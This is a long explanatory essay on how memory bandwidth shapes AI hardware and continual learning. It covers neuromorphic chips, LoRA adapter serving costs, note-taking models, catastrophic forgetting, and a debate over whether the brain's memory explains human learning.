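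*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran a language model on several of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, with each weight limited to three possible values. The chips used up to ten times less energy than edge GPUs, the small processors that go into robots and cameras, and generated text up to four times as fast. Edge GPUs usually process one stream of input, so this is the most favourable comparison for a neuromorphic chip. The experiment doesn't show how Loihi 2 would compare with a data-centre GPU processing a full batch.

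*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares SpiNNaker2, a chip with many small processors designed for spiking networks, with an ordinary processor and a GPU. All three ran the same spiking network, which generates paths described by angle and distance. SpiNNaker2 was faster and used less energy while the network was running, and the GPU used the most energy, at 15 to 18 joules. But moving data on and off the single-chip SpiNNaker2 system took 10 to 100 times more energy than on the other machines.

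The result for running the network also depends on an estimate. The researchers measured SpiNNaker2's energy use for the whole session and assigned a share to running the network based on how long it ran. If the chip draws more power while computing than while loading, the true figure is higher. But loading happens once, so a device that runs the same network for months would spread the energy used for loading over a lot of work.

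Spiking saves little time or energy on a chip that can't skip the gaps between spikes. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 194 million weights. On an NVIDIA gaming card from 2018, it generated 23 tokens a second, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 201 million weights generated 92. The spiking model used about 2.8 joules per token and GPT-2 about 0.9. On an ordinary processor, the difference was only 22%. The energy figures are rough because the researchers measured the card's power only once after each test and multiplied it by the time taken.

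A neuromorphic chip might not help that model either, because only two of its main kinds of matrix operation take spikes as input. The rest use ordinary numbers, as in a non-spiking network. Converting a language model to spikes therefore takes more than changing how its neurons send their output.

Chips that store their synapses in SRAM have the same shortage of memory as Groq's chips. At one synapse per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights would need over 6,000 TrueNorth chips.

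### When brain-like hardware pays off

Supporters of neuromorphic chips have long pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts. In a review, Olin-Ammentorp, who works on such hardware, argues that this is no longer strong evidence for their approach. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Counting two tokens per word, Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 12 language models running on NVIDIA data-centre GPUs use less energy per word than that.

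One objection is that the brain also sees, hears and runs the body while it talks. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts anyway, because a person can't switch those other functions off. A more important objection is that the GPUs look efficient only because they serve many people at once.

The review describes the effect with a simple formula. If b users share a batch, the energy per token is about

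(mb + k) / b,

where k is the energy to read the weights once and m is the additional energy for each user. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights on an H100, reading the weights takes at least 2.8 joules, and the arithmetic for one user takes at most 0.05. One user's token therefore costs about 2.85 joules. With 100 users the cost falls to 0.08.

Whole servers show the same pattern. At full power, the 96-GPU cluster that LMSYS tested would use half a joule per word, a twelfth of what the brain uses, while Yuan and Long's eight-GPU server with a single user would use 350 joules per word, nearly 60 times what the brain uses. Idle chips draw less than full power, so the real gap would be smaller.

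Olin-Ammentorp also compares single operations, estimating that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, a higher range than Byrnes's figures imply. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey used for the review fall below this range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers already reach the bottom of it, and Rubin's specified efficiency is twice that minimum. Olin-Ammentorp expects the remaining gap to close within about a decade.

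If so, making multiplication more efficient is a poor goal for people who want to learn from the brain, because the chip industry is already doing it. Olin-Ammentorp recommends three other goals: dense, cheap memory combined with computation, learning on the device itself, and fewer conversions between analog and digital signals.

One proposal is to divide a device's memory by how often it changes. General knowledge would be stored in flash, which is dense and cheap and wears out only when written to. Recent experience would go into DRAM, SRAM or ReRAM, which can take many more writes. Such a device would probably be slow compared with a GPU, but it wouldn't need hundreds of users to be worth running.

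By this argument, brain-like hardware is useful in machines such as robots and automated laboratories, which have to react to their surroundings immediately on limited power, but it offers little in a data centre serving many users at once. The size of the market for it in robots and laboratories depends on how much computation has to happen on the device. A thousand robots with a good connection could send their requests to the same data centre, which could process them in one batch. Each robot would need its own hardware if the connection were slow or unreliable, or if the robots had learned different weights.

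*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, also treats neuromorphic chips as a complement to GPUs. It adds that neuromorphic chips benefit only if the gaps between spikes are predictable enough to exploit, because otherwise routing and storing the spikes cancels the savings.

### Weights that die with the machine

Neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has pointed out another drawback of brain-like hardware: it loses the separation between software and hardware that ordinary computers have. With that separation, any machine of the right type can run the same program or weights and get the same result, so the weights survive when a machine breaks. To make this possible, engineers make every transistor behave as a reliable switch, which takes more power than letting it vary smoothly.

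Hinton proposed in 2022 that designers could give up the ability to run the same weights on different devices. They could build cheap, low-power analog devices that all differ slightly, and let each one learn weights suited to its own cells and wires. Those weights would be of little use in any other device. He called this mortal computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Human brains work this way. Nobody could use a copy of another person's synapse strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring.

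A mortal device can pass on what it has learned only by example. Another device adjusts its own weights until its answers match the first device's. This process, called distillation, resembles a teacher instructing a pupil, and it is slow. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that speech carries around ten bits of information a second. At that rate, the 12.5 gigabytes that Byrnes once estimated a person has learned would take over 300 years to recite. Pupils need to be told far less because they already know a great deal and work out much of the rest.

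Digital weights can be copied exactly, as fast as the hardware allows. Micron's newest drive could read 1.6 trillion one-byte weights in about a minute, while conveying them in speech at ten bits a second would take about 40,000 years. Exact copies also let a developer train a model in parallel. A thousand copies can each process different data, combine their weight changes, and continue with what the whole group has learned. By 2023, Hinton had come to think that this might make digital intelligence the better kind, despite its high power use.

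Keeping memory and computation together doesn't by itself make a device mortal. Groq's chips, Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 store digital weights, which anyone can copy exactly. An analog grid is an intermediate case. If a developer trains a model on GPUs and then sets the grid's cells to match, the original weights still exist and the grid holds an imperfect copy. The grid's weights become mortal when it goes on learning by itself, because the changes then depend on its own errors. An engineer could measure every cell and set another grid to the same values, but the second grid would have different errors, so it would need some further training, though probably much less than starting again.

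The case for mortal hardware depends on whether very low power requires imprecise devices. The falling energy use of digital arithmetic weakens the case, but the energy that digital chips still need to read large memories supports it.

### What is in use

HBM4 is in commercial use. NVIDIA's August 2026 results listed Vera Rubin racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to TechRadar. Memory mounted directly on a GPU is still at the research stage.

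SRAM-based chips have become products too. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that the Groq racks entered full production in August 2026 and that the cloud company Nebius expects to have them running later that year. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding applications would use Groq chips. In July, AMD agreed to pair its racks with Cerebras's, with AMD's GPUs processing the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generating the answers.

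Neuromorphic chips sell in small numbers for sensors and wearable devices, while Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 are mainly research systems. Analog ReRAM grids and accelerators that compute in flash remain in the laboratory. Developers still usually train networks for neuromorphic chips on GPUs, then copy the weights across. Groq's chips also run models trained elsewhere.

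## Does slow memory make it costly for AI to learn on the job?

Slow memory makes it very expensive to give every user a model with separate weights, because a chip can serve many users with one read from memory only if they share the weights. Small personal additions to shared weights avoid most of that cost. The harder problem seems to be that nobody has a reliable way to teach a trained model new things without damaging what it already knows.

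Continual learning means learning from experience after initial training and retaining what was learned. Brains do this all the time, but companies normally freeze a language model's weights before release. The model can use what someone tells it during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

### A private copy for every user

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example in which 20 H100s take 27 milliseconds to read a 1.6-terabyte model, and 100 people can share that read and get one token each. If each person had a different version of the model, the chips would have to read 160 terabytes to produce the same 100 tokens, and everyone would wait 2.7 seconds.

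Twenty H100s can't hold 100 versions of the model anyway. Holding them all would take 2,000 H100s, which would bring the speed back to 38 tokens a second for each person at 100 times the cost. Newer hardware has the same problem. A Vera Rubin rack has room for 12 copies of this model, but about 450 people have to share one copy to keep the rack's arithmetic units busy.

### Small adapters on shared weights

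Most proposals for personal weights therefore leave the model alone and add a little to it. The standard method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is a weight matrix with h rows and d columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices: A, with h rows and r columns, and B, with r rows and d columns. The number r, called the rank, is much smaller than h or d. An input x then gives

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB.

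The server can calculate xW for everyone with one read of W and then add each person's xAB separately. Merging AB into W beforehand would save some arithmetic, but each person would again need a private copy of W.

A and B together are the adapter. Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has weight matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, or 16.8 million weights each. A rank-8 adapter for one of them has 65,536 weights. Developers usually adapt only the four matrices in each layer's attention step, so over 32 layers the whole adapter has 8.4 million weights, about 0.12% of the model. At rank 64, the adapter would be about 1% of the model.

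For the 1.6-terabyte model, a 1% adapter takes up 16 gigabytes, and reading it adds 0.27 milliseconds per token for each user. The delay is hardly noticeable with one user, but with 100 it adds up to 27 milliseconds. That is as much time as it takes to read the shared model, so everyone's answer takes twice as long. The 100 adapters also take up as much memory as the model, so a provider would need 20 more H100s to hold them. The extra bandwidth would restore the original speed at twice the cost.

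| What each of 100 users has | Weights read for one token each | Time on 20 H100s | H100s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights only | 1.6 TB | 27 ms | 20 |
| Shared weights and a 0.1% adapter | 1.76 TB | 29 ms | 22 |
| Shared weights and a 1% adapter | 3.2 TB | 53 ms | 40 |
| A private copy | 160 TB | 2,700 ms | 2,000 |

If an adapter is a fraction f of the model and b people share each read, the chips read

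1/b + f

times the size of the model for each token. With a 1% adapter this never falls below 1%, however many people use the service. At 295 users, which is enough to fill an H100's arithmetic capacity, each token takes four times as much reading as it would without adapters. Chips that need larger batches lose more. On a Vera Rubin rack with 450 users, the adapters would stretch the read from 1.1 to 6.3 milliseconds.

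In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured how fast one A100, the generation of GPU before the H100, could serve a small model, Llama-7B, with many rank-8 adapters. Their system handled 8.05 requests a second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that kept a full copy of the model for each adapter, with the adapter merged in, handled 2.04 requests a second with 5 copies and ran out of memory at 100.

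S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the host computer's memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs, predicting the next ones from the queue. Beyond about 100 adapters, adding more hardly changed how many were in use at any moment, so the speed stopped falling. The result doesn't mean that 2,000 people were using the GPU at the same moment.

Batches with many different adapters do run slower. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, served 256 requests at once on H100s with Mistral-7B, a model about the size of Llama-7B. Going from 8 to 128 different adapters raised the time per token from 36 to 80 milliseconds. Slow memory probably explains little of this increase, even though it resembles the doubling calculated above. A rank-64 adapter for a model this size takes up about 130 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can read 120 of those in 5 milliseconds.

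Much of the delay comes from software. The standard serving program prepares GPU work for each adapter as if all 256 requests used it, so an adapter with ten requests gets sixteen blocks of work when it needs only one. Li and colleagues matched the work to the actual requests and got 2.4 times the throughput. They reached three times by also dropping the adapter partway through many answers, which lowered accuracy by about 3% on average across the models and tasks they tested. When a provider has several servers, assigning adapters to them by size and demand can double S-LoRA's throughput, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025).

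Better software can't add GPU memory. In *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), a test server running Mistral-7B handled 78 requests a second with 128 adapters in GPU memory, but 46 with 256. The extra adapters left too little room for the KV caches, so the server had to split its batches. Moving what the adapters had in common into shared matrices made each adapter 16 times smaller, but recovered only 9% at 256 adapters.

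A 1% adapter would be large enough to hold a lot of learning. At 16 gigabytes, it would exceed the 12.5 gigabytes that Byrnes first estimated a person learns in total, though it would be smaller than the 100-gigabyte limit he later adopted. But having that much space doesn't show that a training method could fill it with anything useful.

### Updating and consolidating weights

Serving a personal model only requires reading its weights from memory, but learning also requires writing them. *Estimation of Energy-dissipation Lower-bounds for Neuromorphic Learning-in-memory* (Chen, Ahsan and colleagues, 2024) divides the energy used in learning into three "walls". The memory wall is the energy used to fetch weights, which most of the calculations so far have covered. The update wall is the energy used to write weights often and precisely enough for learning to work. The consolidation wall is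 the energy used to keep moving weights between fast and slow storage, because the memory near the processor is too small to hold them all.

The update wall's importance for a language model depends on how often the model learns. Suppose a person gives the 1.6-terabyte model 40,000 tokens of new experience a day, about 30,000 words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the day's text needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Twenty H100s, each doing 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, could finish in about 19 seconds. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about 20 cents.

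A model that updated all its weights after every token would have to read them to make its prediction, read them again to trace the error, and write the new values back. That would take at least 80 milliseconds per token, or 53 minutes for the day, and cost about $36. This is about 170 times as much as it would cost to save up the day's experience and learn it all at once. Both estimates assume peak speeds and ignore the extra memory that training needs, so the real costs would be higher.

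A provider could also train many people's adapters together. The chips would use each read of the model's weights for the whole group and write only the adapters, which takes 0.27 milliseconds per user for each update.

Consolidation would mainly delay the start of a conversation. Micron's newest drive could load a 16-gigabyte adapter in about half a second, but it would need a minute to load a private copy of the whole model. A million such adapters would fill 16 petabytes of storage.

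In-memory computing lowers only the memory wall, and Chen and colleagues warn that it can make the update wall worse. Memory that keeps its contents without power holds each value behind an energy barrier, which the chip has to overcome to change the value. They give the barrier needed for reliable storage as

E = kT ln(1/δ),

where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion and δ is the rate at which values leak away, as a fraction of the fastest rate at which the device can switch. For a δ of one in a trillion, E is about a ten-millionth of a picojoule at room temperature. In resistive memory the barrier can be as high as 1 picojoule, nearly nine million times as much.

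Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the barrier low while a weight is still changing and raising it as learning settles. Their proposal is theoretical and draws on the brain, where synapses become easier or harder to change depending on their age and the task. The brain is also thought to store new experience in the hippocampus, where changes are easy, before moving it to the cortex. If so, some of the brain's learning happens after the experience too.

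### Learning by taking notes

A model can also learn without changing its weights. If a user puts instructions, examples or notes into the conversation, the model's attention step uses them for every token it writes. The drawback of this in-context learning is a longer KV cache, which the chips must store and read separately for each user.

Sheng and colleagues point out that an adapter matrix of rank r takes as much memory as a layer's keys or values for r tokens. Each of the four adapted matrices needs both an A and a B, so a full adapter takes as much memory as 4r tokens of conversation. On Llama-7B, a rank-64 adapter equals 256 tokens, or less than a page of text. Newer models have smaller caches per token, so an adapter of the same size equals more tokens. Sixteen gigabytes holds the cache for 44,000 tokens on Mistral Large 2, at 360 kilobytes per token, and 270,000 tokens on DeepSeek-V3,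 at 60 kilobytes. Past those lengths, reading notes takes more memory bandwidth than reading a 1% adapter.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that for most practical purposes a model can keep notes instead of changing its weights. When the model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories that stay in its context, and longer documentation that it stores on disk and looks up when needed. In the post's example, a model can read a million tokens at once and reserves half of them for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them.

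At DeepSeek-V3's rate, 500,000 tokens of notes take up 30 gigabytes, about twice as much as the 1% adapter. At Mistral's rate, they take up 180 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold. The post treats 1,000 tokens per task as a worst case, since most memories could just be pointers to the documentation. If colleagues used the same notes, the chips could also store just one copy of that part of the cache.

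People can read notes, correct them and give them to a different model, and these advantages don't depend on memory bandwidth. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, so its owner has to train it again for each new release.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that notes can't replace practice. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. If each student had only one try and then left written instructions for the next, nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. He found that a model helping him with an essay began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. A programming assistant undid an optimisation that he and it had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

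Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that users have hardly tried to teach the model. They could give it many examples of the essays they like, or write the reason for an optimisation into the code, where the model would see it. He adds that employers spend years training people, while nobody had put comparable effort into one AI worker. His answer suits the essay and the code better than the saxophone, because the model could use a written reason directly, but some skills may be too hard to put into words. He says that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone, but accepts that a language model could not do this alone.

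Models still took notes poorly in some 2026 tests. *MEMENTO* (2026) gave models a tool for writing notes before their context ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never used it in 337 test cases. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, wrote valid notes in only about 6% of its attempts, mostly because it repeated the same note. The researchers trained it on about 6,000 examples with good notes, and reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy. Commercial assistants do write memories, so GPT-5.5's result may reflect this test set-up more than its ability. But the training shows that developers can teach models to take notes.

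*ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites several studies in which models stopped improving, or got worse, as users added more material to the context. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that training on longer, more informative texts makes a model rely more on its context and less on knowledge in its weights. Training a model to use long notes may therefore weaken the stored knowledge that makes the notes easy to understand.

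Keeping notes in context is also similar to changing a model's weights. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows mathematically that a KV cache has exactly the same effect as a weight change whose size depends on the current query. In that sense, a model with notes already has personal weights, but only while the notes stay in its context.

### How new learning overwrites old

A network can lose old skills when it trains on new material, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, long before memory bandwidth limited neural networks.

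A unit with two weights can show the effect. Its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. With weights of 1 and 0, it has correctly learned to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Now it must learn to output 3 when both inputs are 1. It currently outputs 1, and both weights contributed equally to the error, so training raises each by 1. The new weights of 2 and 1 give the right output for the new inputs, but the old inputs now give 2 instead of 1.

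Weights of 1 and 2 would have produced both correct answers. Training would have found them if it had alternated between the old example and the new one. This method, called rehearsal, also works in large networks, but the developer has to keep the old examples or generate substitutes and train on them again. Rehearsing ten old tokens for every new one would raise the cost of the day's learning described above from 20 cents to about $2.

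LoRA helps because it limits how far training can move the model, and forgetting tends to increase with that distance. Earlier studies usually added many facts at once. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which models were trained on one fact after another without resetting the weights in between. In some cases a model stopped giving the right answer but still assigned it a higher probability than before learning the fact. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve facts that are still stored in the weights.

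Simple weight updates during use may not store much. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights scored 47 points lower on questions about a text of about 4,000 tokens when it could see only part of the text. Updating its weights on the whole text recovered none of the loss. The same model chose the right answer to 73% of legal questions before training on four worked examples and 72% after. These updates were small and quick, so the results don't rule out slower methods.

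More elaborate methods do better:

- *Context distillation* trains a model to answer without a text as it would have answered with the text in view. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network, trained beforehand, to turn a document straight into an adapter with a similar effect.
- *Cortex* (2026) trains low-rank changes to a model's feedforward blocks, using questions that someone might later ask about the material. It stores less per weight in mixture-of-experts models, because some experts see few of the training tokens.
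- *CLaaS* (2026) offers continual learning as a service, in which a model learns from feedback on its work for users and rehearses its earlier experience.
- *GradMem* (2026) leaves the weights fixed and trains a few extra memory vectors for each text, so users can still share every read of the weights.

In November 2026 several groups reported that AI systems could edit weights directly, without ordinary training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), an AI editor's changes to a model's weights helped about as much as eight examples in the prompt. On maths problems the changes raised the score from 40.8% to 59.1%. But the unedited model scored 59.0% with a short phrase added to its prompt, and 67.4% with sixteen worked solutions. The edit seems to have stored the equivalent of a brief instruction.

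*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how GPT-6 Astra fixed a known bug in the weights of a model thousands of times smaller, which raised that model's score on a maths test sixfold. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people.

Another team let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights. The best edit raised its maths score from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In five of the eight sessions, the model ended by withdrawing its edit, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as continual learning requires. Nobody had independently repeated the result by late November.

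### Is the obstacle memory or method?

Slow memory does not seem to be the main obstacle to continual learning, which also works poorly in small models, where it is practical to give each user their own weights. A model with 27 billion one-byte weights fits on a single H100, and a researcher who has the chip to themselves loses nothing by changing every weight. Yet in these models, simple updates store almost nothing, and learning new facts makes them forget old ones.

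Some companies would also pay for a private copy of the 1.6-terabyte model if it could learn their business as well as an experienced employee. Twenty H100s cost about $40 an hour, or $80,000 for 2,000 working hours, and the KV cache would add to that. A company's staff could share the copy.

Developers can also avoid personal weights by training one shared set on the experience of many users and serving it in large batches as before. Patel thinks that once models can learn as people do, this pooling could bring a sudden jump in ability, because one model would gain the experience of all its copies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an early version in which developers add a round of training every week and later every day. A shared model still couldn't store what a company wants to keep private, so some learning would have to stay in notes or adapters.

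Mowshowitz quotes a reply to Patel from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who attributes the gap to how models learn. Greenblatt says people notice when something went well or badly and can change a lot after one experience, while models learn less from each example and are worse at judging their own work. He considers these differences of degree and expects models to improve at both. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028.

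Hardware may still influence which methods researchers look for. Adapters and notes fit the way companies serve models now, while a method that changed all of a large model's weights from moment to moment would incur the 170-fold overhead calculated above. A study cited in *CLaaS* found that larger language models forgot more, which so far is evidence against the idea that the brain forgets less because it has so many spare synapses.

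## Does the brain's memory explain how people learn rocket engineering?

The brain's memory probably doesn't explain how people learn rocket engineering. The brain has far more memory than any one chip and uses much less energy to read it, but those advantages mainly affect how quickly and cheaply a computer could do the same work. The best remaining argument for a link is that having so many synapses may help people learn from little experience, but nobody has shown that it does. A language model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card has beaten a human expert at designing rockets in simulation.

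### The 2023 exchange

The claim comes from the comments on *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, a LessWrong post by Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts. The post itself doesn't mention the brain's memory. Heninger (2023) argued that an ordinary computer probably can't simulate a whole brain, and that an AI able to do everything people do would be "extraordinarily difficult or impossible" to build. Engineers make sure that every bit is either 0 or 1, despite the random motion of the atoms around it. Brains have no such protection, so tiny fluctuations may grow until they change what a person does. Heninger thought that some of these fluctuations might be quantum effects, and he doubted that a program with a random number generator could imitate them. He also pointed out that nobody has managed to emulate the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons.

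Byrnes replied that brains can do things like invent quantum mechanics because they run algorithms suited to such work, and that chaos isn't what makes any algorithm succeed. He argued that people can learn how rocket engines work even though our ancestors never had to learn anything like it, so evolution can't have built a special mechanism for the subject. The brain's learning method must instead rely on assumptions that hold almost everywhere, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. Byrnes couldn't see how a method with so few assumptions could be impossibly complicated, though he accepted that the knowledge a person gains with it can be extremely intricate.

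One commenter objected that evolution doesn't design anything and tends to produce contraptions. But a messy mechanism can still carry out a simple method, and Byrnes's argument only requires that evolution never had a chance to adapt brains specifically to rocket engineering. His argument is weaker against the idea that the brain has a complicated mechanism for learning in general, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals learn about the physical world.

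Heninger answered with an analogy to quantum computers. Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer factor large numbers quickly, while an ordinary computer needs an enormous amount of computation to do the same. Neurons, he suggested, might also behave in ways that are hard to simulate with bits. Byrnes agreed that this was coherent. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying large matrices, ordinary processors are fast at long chains of multiplications where each step depends on the one before, and neurons might be fast at something else that intelligence needs. But he saw no reason to believe it. Mathematicians knew slow ways to factor numbers long before anyone had a quantum computer, whereas nobody has a design for a superintelligent agent that fails only because chips are too slow. Heninger replied that nobody knows how to build such an agent, and that chips would also run a model of neurons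 extremely slowly.

Another commenter then asked Heninger to be more specific about what happens in brains that both helps with something like learning rocket engineering and is hard to replicate on a digital computer.

A user called Noosphere89 answered in Heninger's place, writing that the brain has a "much better balance between memory and computation operations" than current AI, with far more memory, much better bandwidth and no Von Neumann bottleneck. Noosphere89 put the brain's memory at 2.5 petabytes, far more than measurements of synapses support, but added that even a lower figure would exceed the memory of nearly every AI of the time.

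### The reply as an argument

Noosphere89's comment describes hardware, and the question was about learning. To answer it, the comment needs some steps that it leaves out:

1. The brain has more memory than AI systems do.
2. The brain reads its memory faster.
3. So the brain has a better balance between memory and computation, and avoids the Von Neumann bottleneck.
4. People depend on this balance to learn subjects such as rocket engineering.
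5. Digital computers can't easily match it.
6. So the brain has something that helps people learn rocket engineering and is hard to replicate digitally.

The claim about capacity is true for a single chip or a single model. Even at 2 bits per synapse, the brain would hold 25 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than 300 H100s, while the largest models with published sizes take up one or two terabytes. But AI companies own many thousands of chips, and five of NVIDIA's newest racks could hold 100 terabytes.

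The claim about reading speed was true of one H100 in 2023, but a single Rubin GPU now reads memory about as fast as the brain, and a rack reads much faster. The brain is still far ahead only in reading speed per watt.

The balance between memory and computation is harder to judge. The less circular measure still favours the brain, but it depends on Carlsmith's rough estimate of how much the brain computes, so calling the comparison "non-speculative" is too strong.

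Digital chips that store their weights in SRAM come much closer to the brain's balance of memory and computation. Matching the brain this way would take a great many chips, so it would be expensive but not impossible. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, the post that Noosphere89 cited as support, is also about cost and doesn't argue that slow memory limits what a model can learn.

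Everything then depends on whether people need this balance in order to learn, and Noosphere89 gave no evidence for that.

### A slower machine can run the same method

Suppose someone knew exactly how the brain learns and ran a brain-sized network on a computer that kept its 100 terabytes of synapses on one very large solid-state drive. A drive as fast as Micron's newest would read 28 gigabytes a second, while the brain reads 10 to 100 terabytes a second, so the computer would be at least 360 to 3,600 times slower than a person. It would learn the same things, but a four-year engineering degree would take it between 1,400 and 14,000 years.

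Five Vera Rubin racks could keep up with the person. Their electricity would cost about $90 an hour at full power, not including the price of the racks. The same method therefore gives the same result on either machine, and bandwidth determines how long it takes and what it costs.

Capacity is different, because a computer has to leave out whatever doesn't fit in its memory. But knowledge of rocket engineering doesn't take up much room. If a degree required reading 40 textbooks of 300,000 words each, their plain text would take up about 72 megabytes. Byrnes's upper limit for everything a person has learned, 100 gigabytes, would fit on one Rubin GPU. If learning rocket engineering needs 100 terabytes, the space must be for the process of learning rather than for what the student ends up knowing.

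Noosphere89 could reasonably be defended on the grounds that slow memory could have delayed the discovery of a better learning method. Researchers can't discover a method by trial and error if each trial takes a thousand years, and neural networks looked unpromising for decades, until computers were fast enough to train large ones. Byrnes's comparison with factoring doesn't rule this out, because anyone can check a factoring method on small numbers, whereas a learning method might show its strengths only in a very large network. This defence gets weaker as racks get faster.

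Even if the defence is right, it supports only Heninger's claim that chips run a model of neurons slowly. It weakens his deeper claim that computers can't copy what neurons do. Digital computers are designed to store numbers and read them back, which involves neither chaos nor quantum effects. Noosphere89 elsewhere described memory as a non-algorithmic difference between brains and language models, which implies that a computer with enough memory could run the brain's algorithm.

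Noosphere89 and Byrnes could also both be right, because a simple learning method can need an enormous memory. The nearest neighbour method, for instance, stores every example and answers a new question by copying the answer to the most similar old one. It takes only a few lines of code, but the memory it needs grows with every example.

### Learning from less text

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, at least 3,000 times as many.

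*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, finds none of the usual explanations satisfactory. Some researchers say people aren't short of data, because they also take in a huge stream of sights, sounds and touch. The essay responds that most of this stream is predictable, and that an image contains about as much information as a few hundred or a thousand tokens. Blind and deaf people also often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

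Children can also choose what to learn about, whereas a model in training gets whatever its developers supply. This could in theory explain the whole gap, but children often watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game largely at random. According to the essay, training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks, which counts against the idea that models mainly lack a body.

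The gap also shrinks when models learn from data similar to what people or animals get. The essay cites tests in which models trained on about as much text as a child encounters, learned a language from a single book, or were compared with newly hatched chickens raised in virtual reality. It concludes that neural networks are roughly as good as people and animals at learning from small amounts of data. If so, part of the gap exists because developers had trillions of tokens available and used them.

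The remaining explanation, and the closest to Noosphere89's claim, is that people have far more synapses for each thing they experience. Researchers find that larger models learn more from each example than smaller ones in nearly every kind of task. A person with 100 trillion synapses who has encountered 290 million tokens of language has about 340,000 synapses per token. Developers often train models on about 20 tokens per weight, a rule of thumb DeepMind published in 2022. By this rough measure, the brain has nearly seven million times as many connections per token as such a model, though most of its synapses serve sight, movement and other things besides language.

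In an essay that builds on this, Gwern proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered collections of text, changing the weights by unusually large amounts at each step. The networks would memorise little and perform badly for most of training, then jump to a solution that works well on new problems. Gwern describes the proposal as speculative.

Several observations in the essay don't fit well with the idea that the brain's large memory explains how people learn. Brain volume has only a modest effect on intelligence among people. Chimpanzees' brains are less than a third the size of ours, yet they often seem to match some people in ingenuity. Children can lose large parts of the brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well. Larger models memorise more, and GPT-3 could often reproduce whole pages after training on them once, which hardly anyone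 can do after reading a page. If extra synapses help people learn, they must help in some way that developers have not yet seen in large language models.

Current hardware is good enough to test the idea. Training a network of 100 trillion weights on 290 million tokens would take about 1.75 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per weight per token. Standard training methods store about 16 bytes per weight, so the network would need 1.6 petabytes of memory, or 78 Vera Rubin racks. At their peak 16-bit speed, those racks would finish in a little over two hours, or in less than a day at a tenth of that speed. They contain about 5,600 GPUs, while NVIDIA plans for 40,000 in a single large data centre. It would be harder to find a training method that benefits from so many weights.

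### Hinton's opposite conclusion

In 2023 Hinton compared the same two quantities, connections and knowledge, and drew the opposite conclusion. Language models have far fewer connections than the brain but know much more than any one person, so he suggested that GPT-4 may have "actually got a much better learning algorithm than us" (quoted in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*).

His comparison is a serious problem for the view that the brain's advantage is its larger memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about a sixtieth as many weights as the brain has synapses. If synapses mainly stored facts, people should easily know more than the model, but Gwern doubts that anyone alive would come close to a language model on a test as broad as the models' benchmarks. He adds that researchers have proposed many learning rules that real synapses could follow, and that none works better than backpropagation,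 the standard method of tracing errors back through a network.

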